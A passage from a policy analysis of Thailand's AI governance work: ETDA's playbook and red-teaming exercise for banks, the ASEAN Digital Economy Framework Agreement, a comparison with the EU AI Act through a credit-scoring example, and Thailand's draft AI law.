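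Thailand's contribution also includes red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. AI Governance Week included what Tech for Good Institute calls the country's first AI red-teaming exercise, which focused on banking. The sessions covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data it learns from. The Thai banking sector's computer emergency response team argued that banks need common security standards because they already use AI to verify customers, spot unusual transactions and run chatbots. Banks elsewhere in ASEAN use AI for similar jobs, and attackers can reuse a method across borders, so Thai findings could soon be useful abroad if the banks agree to share them.

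ETDA plans to feed the results of assessments, workshops, red teaming and actual incidents back into its tools, and to share the lessons with regional and global networks. It also plans a governance sandbox, according to Post Today. More than 1,000 people attended AI Governance Week in person and over 24,000 watched online, with 77 speakers from 53 organisations. These figures are evidence of interest, but not that anyone has changed how they govern AI.

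It is unclear whether another ASEAN government has used the playbook. The best-documented users of ETDA's work are the Thai banking sector and the 100 Thai teachers in its schools pilot. Pattaya Mail describes the center's help to other countries as still expected. A published assessment by a ministry in another member state, or a regulator's decision to accept one made with the Thai playbook, would be much better evidence of a regional contribution than conference attendance.

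### The digital economy agreement

Thailand's most substantial achievement for the region is in trade, where it chaired the committee that negotiated the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a set of common rules for digital business. The credit belongs to the negotiators rather than to Chaichana. Talks began in September 2023, and the ministers' 2024 statement gave the end of 2025 as the target for finishing them. Officials concluded them about five months late, at a meeting in Manila from 27 to 29 May 2026, according to *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026). Singapore's trade ministry thanked Thailand for its work as chair in a statement carried by the British Chamber of Commerce Philippines.

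Member states signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. Cepeda (2026) reports in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* that it is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce. It enters into force 180 days after signing, which would be in mid-May 2027. In October 2025, Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), had expected a longer wait of 12 to 18 months.

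The agreement covers AI but is mainly about other digital economy issues. Manila Bulletin's *ASEAN concludes negotiations for landmark digital economy pact* (2026) lists digital trade, data governance, digital identity, electronic payments, online safety and competition policy before emerging technologies such as AI. JETRO described an earlier version of the text as including provisions on AI governance and a framework for cooperation on emerging technologies. A binding agreement can contain weak commitments. If the AI provision requires governments only to cooperate, a state could meet it by attending meetings, whereas a duty to recognise each other's safety tests would change what companies have to do.

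Other parts of the agreement may affect AI more. Clearer rules on moving data across borders would help a company that trains or runs one system for several ASEAN countries. The agreement also protects source code. Similar clauses in other trade agreements usually stop governments from demanding a company's code as a condition of entering the market, often with exceptions for regulators. The breadth of the exceptions in this agreement could determine how closely an agency such as ETDA may inspect a foreign AI system.

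The agreement also lets countries that are ready start a project while others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this would keep ASEAN from moving at the speed of its slowest member. As an example, he said a few countries could open data flows in one sector, with safeguards for privacy and national security. The same arrangement could work for AI if, for instance, Thailand and two or three neighbours agreed to accept each other's impact assessments. But the early projects Gan named were digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents.

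## Voluntary guidance or binding law: ASEAN, the EU and Thailand's own draft

The ASEAN Guide and the EU AI Act cover many of the same risks. Companies can ignore the Guide without penalty, but the Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover for banned uses of AI. Thailand has so far relied on guidance, but its draft AI law borrows the EU's risk-based structure, and Chaichana has said a guideline for state agencies will become mandatory.

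### The ASEAN Guide beside the EU AI Act

| | ASEAN Guide | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding throughout the EU |
| Scope | Mainly organisations that design or use "traditional" AI | Providers and deployers of AI systems, and providers of general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots |
| Risk classes | The deployer places its own system on a grid | The law sets four levels, from banned to minimal risk |
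| Duties for risky systems | Suggested testing, documentation and human involvement | Required risk controls, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale |
| Enforcement | None | National authorities, with the European Commission overseeing general-purpose models |
| Highest fine | None | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

The Act also applies outside Europe. According to the text in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a Thai company must comply if it sells an AI system in the EU or if people there use the system's output. The Act exempts purely military systems and those built only for scientific research.

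The EU and ASEAN differ most in who decides what counts as risky. The European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and names high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. A company cannot move its product out of the high-risk class just because it thinks harm is unlikely. The ASEAN Guide bans nothing and leaves the risk rating to the organisation that wants to use the system.

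The maximum fine for most breaches of the Act is €15 million or 3% of turnover, less than for banned practices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a copy of the amended penalty rules. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones.

Much of this is not yet in force. The bans began to apply in February 2025, the rules on general-purpose models in August 2025, and most other provisions on 2 August 2026. But the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline, according to the law firm Garrigues' note *AI Digital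 Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows an official European standard, so without standards companies have to work out for themselves how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus gave more time without fixing this. The delay is a warning to ASEAN governments, most of which have fewer specialists than the EU, but it is not evidence that the duties are wrong.

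### A credit-scoring system under three sets of rules

Suppose that a bank buys software that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and that its loan officers usually follow the score.

Under the ASEAN Guide, the bank would estimate how likely a wrong refusal is, how badly it could hurt an applicant and how many people it could affect. It would probably have a person make the decision or supervise the software. It should also test whether the score is unfair to some groups, tell applicants that it uses AI, be able to give reasons for a refusal and consider offering human review. But the bank could decide that a refused loan is a minor harm and let the software decide alone, and no authority would check that judgment.

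In the EU, credit scoring is high-risk by law. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, lists software that scores people on their income and payment history for consumer loans or mortgages as high-risk. A score that a credit agency sells to other companies also counts. Software that values collateral, handles complaints or monitors loans after the bank has granted them does not count, so a bank may use several AI systems in its lending department and have only one that is high-risk.

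The software company must set up a quality management system and put its product through a conformity assessment before selling it, according to *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* by AFME, a financial industry body. The bank must use the system correctly, oversee it and monitor how it works. It must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before starting to use it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. A refused applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the decision, a right summarised in the European Commission's *Article 86*. Because of the postponement, the high-risk duties do not bind a European bank until December 2027, although other laws, such as data protection law, already do.

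The Thai draft is harder to apply to credit scoring. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) summarises the version that ETDA released on 2 July 2026. A royal decree would designate high-risk systems from among those that affect national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. Finance is not on that list, so credit scoring may fall outside the high-risk class. It could still be regulated, because a further decree may require certain systems to register or obtain a licence, and the financial regulator could write its own requirements. The draft also bans AI that causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data. A credit score that marked down everyone from one province might break that ban, depending on how a court read "irrelevant".

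If a decree made credit scoring high-risk, the bank would have to manage the risks, follow the software company's instructions, assign capable staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report unforeseen risks. Fines would run from 1 million to 5 million baht (roughly US$30,000 to US$150,000), which a large bank could treat as a small cost.

Compensation could cost more than the fines. The draft makes those responsible jointly liable for damage even if they were not at fault, unless the damage resulted from force majeure, the victim's own conduct or an official order. An applicant would therefore not have to prove that the bank had been careless, but would still have to show that the software caused a loss, which is difficult when the loan was never made. For credit scoring, the Thai draft may require less than the EU does before a system goes into use, while holding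 the bank strictly liable afterwards.

### Uneven capacity and the case for a legal minimum

*Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance* (Trajano, 2025) gives the best regional evidence for starting with guidance. Trajano, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, surveyed the member states and found that Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos had no dedicated national AI strategy or agency. Singapore had published a governance framework for companies in 2019 and a testing toolkit in 2022. ASEAN also has no parliament that could pass a regional law. If its members agreed to copy the EU Act, several would have nobody to inspect AI systems, and the law would go largely unenforced.

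But Trajano argues that guidance is not enough in the long run, and that binding rules should follow once states have the basic capacity. Gaps between national laws give bad actors room to operate, and unclear rules make disputes over AI harder to settle. Trajano wants Singapore to go first because it has the expertise and its example could encourage its neighbours to align their laws. If the region waits until every government is ready, the least prepared one could delay the rest.

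A common minimum could also be much smaller than the EU Act. The Philippines responded to deepfakes in its midterm elections with a binding resolution on openness about AI in campaigns, without first creating a large AI regulator. From December 2026 the EU bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Police and courts in Southeast Asia could enforce a similar ban without teams of AI auditors, though they would need help with services based abroad. Uneven capacity is a good reason not to copy the EU's high-risk rules across ASEAN, but a much weaker reason to reject a short list of shared bans. The harder obstacle is that every member would have to agree to the list.

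### Whether companies follow voluntary guidance

Companies that already want to behave well can use guidance at once, and an agency can revise it without going through parliament. Thailand, for example, issued guidelines on AI procurement and on redesigning jobs around AI while its legislation was on hold, according to *Thailand turns pro-AI development after Big Tech, China investment rush* (Yoo, 2024).

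Legal rules can also give guidance more force. Under Thailand's 2025 draft principles, as Tilleke & Gibbins describe them, providers of high-risk AI would have had to manage their risks with a system such as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Falling short of the standard would not automatically have broken the law, but a provider could have been liable if harm followed. The 2026 draft adds an incentive by letting the government favour companies that follow good practice when it selects projects for investment promotion.

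The argument against voluntary rules is that they have the least effect on the companies that most need them. A lender that profits from a biased score has little reason to look for the bias. *An intelligent approach to AI governance* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025) reports that Sak, the ETDA adviser who helped write Thailand's guidance, had come to a similar view by June 2025. He argued that enforcement had so far rested on soft law and that Thailand needed an AI law. His change of mind carries some weight, though his agency also stood to gain powers from a law.

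Little direct evidence supports either side. No study found so far compares what companies did before and after the ASEAN Guide came out. A record of AI systems that companies changed or withdrew because of an assessment would help settle the matter.

ASEAN's follow-up projects have not filled this gap. There are no known tests or research by the ASEAN AI Safety Network, and no known results from the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap, a separate regional plan. Thairath's *DE Board Approves Stronger AI Governance* (2026) reports a more concrete product, a course on applying responsible AI that ASEAN members jointly approved. The course is part of a wider framework that also includes a skills checklist and a tool for assessing an organisation's readiness.

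### Vietnam's law and the problem of fit

Vietnam has become the first country in Southeast Asia to enact a dedicated AI law, according to *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026), by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. The firm describes Vietnam's law as risk-based, like the EU Act and the Thai draft, and suggests that rules in the region are beginning to converge. When Trajano surveyed other ASEAN members in 2025, Indonesia was adapting existing laws and held the operator of an AI system liable unless the user had been negligent. Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore relied mostly on guidelines, and the Philippines mostly on rules for particular problems.

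Separate national laws can be compatible if regulators accept the same evidence of compliance, such as a risk management system that follows ISO/IEC 42001. National laws may even help, because a regulator with legal powers can formally accept a foreign test as meeting a legal requirement, and voluntary guidance creates no such requirement.

The details of the Thai draft make this less likely. A foreign provider that serves Thai users would have to appoint a local representative, and a company active across ASEAN could need one in every country that copied the rule. A national committee could require companies to process data inside Thailand for AI services of national importance, so one regional data center might no longer be enough. Thailand and the EU can also use the term "high-risk" for different systems, as the credit-scoring example shows. Even if governments adopt the same risk levels,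 companies will save little work until governments also agree on which systems belong in each level and whose tests to accept.

### The Brussels effect and the discussion in Munich

The risk-based model has spread partly through the "Brussels effect", in which companies and governments outside the EU adopt its rules. A Thai exporter may follow the EU Act for all its customers because running two versions of a product is expensive. A government may copy the law because it needs a model and the EU has already written one. ETDA's early drafts, for example, followed the EU's framework.

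Chaichana took part in a public discussion on the subject while Thailand was still working on those drafts. On 3 November 2022, five days before ETDA launched its AI clinic, he appeared on a panel at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) with Christian Djeffal, a professor of law, science and technology. According to TUM's event page, the panel discussed trends in AI governance and the approaches that Europe and other regions might take, and the question of a Brussels effect came up. The page does not identify who raised it or attribute any opinion to Chaichana, so the event is not evidence that he welcomed or opposed European influence.

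### Thailand's changes of course

Thailand began drafting AI rules early. In late 2022 the office of its national digital economy commission published a draft royal decree on businesses that use AI, and in 2023 ETDA published a draft AI Act. In November 2024 Sak told Yoo that Thailand had been close to adopting a law until a few months before, but would now wait "four or five years". He said this was because generative AI had proved more useful than officials expected. Microsoft, Huawei and others had also announced large investments in Thai data centers, which gave the government a reason to avoid rules that might deter them.

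The wait was much shorter than he predicted. ETDA presented new draft principles in May 2025 and consulted on them until 23 June, according to *Thailand* (2026), from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Leesa-nguansuk reported that the agency planned to send them to the Cabinet by the end of July, but another year passed before a full bill appeared. Official forecasts of the timing have therefore been first too late and then too early.

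The 2025 principles left the lists of banned and high-risk AI to regulators, on the theory that a health or transport regulator knows its own field best. They also raised the option of a right to an explanation and an appeal, perhaps only for high-risk AI. The 2026 bill keeps much of that flexibility, but it writes two bans into the law itself and replaces the proposed duty of care with liability without fault. MLex reports that the bill still leaves many of the main duties to later royal decrees and guidance. Most companies therefore can't yet tell what they would have to do.

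It is also unclear how much power ETDA would have. Tech for Good Institute describes powers to suspend services and block systems, but these are more limited in Tilleke & Gibbins' fuller account. The regulator could order a company to correct its safeguards, but would need the minister's approval and a court order to suspend or recall a system. Blocking would also go through a court, and only after a provider had failed to comply. This safeguard matters because a mistaken block could cut off every Thai user of a service. Rajah & Tann Asia says the draft does not clearly name a single regulator.

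The consultation closed on 14 August 2026. ETDA then had to review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the text before the ministry could take it to the Cabinet for approval in principle. The bill would then go through the ordinary legislative process. Rajah & Tann Asia expected all this to take between six months and two years. In mid-August, Tech for Good Institute listed the Cabinet's review as still to come, and no later report of approval has been found.

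### Mandatory rules for state agencies

The government could bind its own agencies sooner. At AI Governance Week in June 2026, Chaichana said ETDA's guideline would, once approved, "transition from a voluntary guideline to a mandatory framework" for all state agencies that use AI. GovInsider took the remark from the Bangkok Post. The remark is his clearest known statement in favour of compulsory AI rules, but it concerns Thai state agencies, not private companies or other ASEAN members.

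He was probably referring to the AI Governance Guideline for Executives, which a committee under the digital minister approved that same week. According to Thairath, the guideline has three parts: an AI governance council with defined responsibilities in each organisation, a strategy for using AI, and oversight of AI operations. It still had to go to a higher digital economy board and then to the Cabinet. The guideline sounds less mandatory in Thairath's account than in Chaichana's. Thairath reports that the purpose is to inform public agencies so that they can implement it, and mentions no penalty. How mandatory it becomes will depend on whether anyone checks that agencies comply and what happens if they do not.

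Starting with the state makes sense because UNESCO found gaps in how Thai public bodies buy and use AI, and because people cannot switch to another provider when a government office treats them unfairly. ETDA would also learn which parts of its guidance work before the law applied to thousands of companies.

Thailand can adopt binding rules at home and still follow ASEAN's guidance, which leaves each government free to choose its own methods. A duty on Thai ministries affects other countries only through what those ministries buy. The draft AI Act, however, would cover conduct abroad that affects people in Thailand. A developer in Hanoi or Jakarta with Thai users would have to follow Thai law as well as its own country's, whatever its government thought of the Thai approach.
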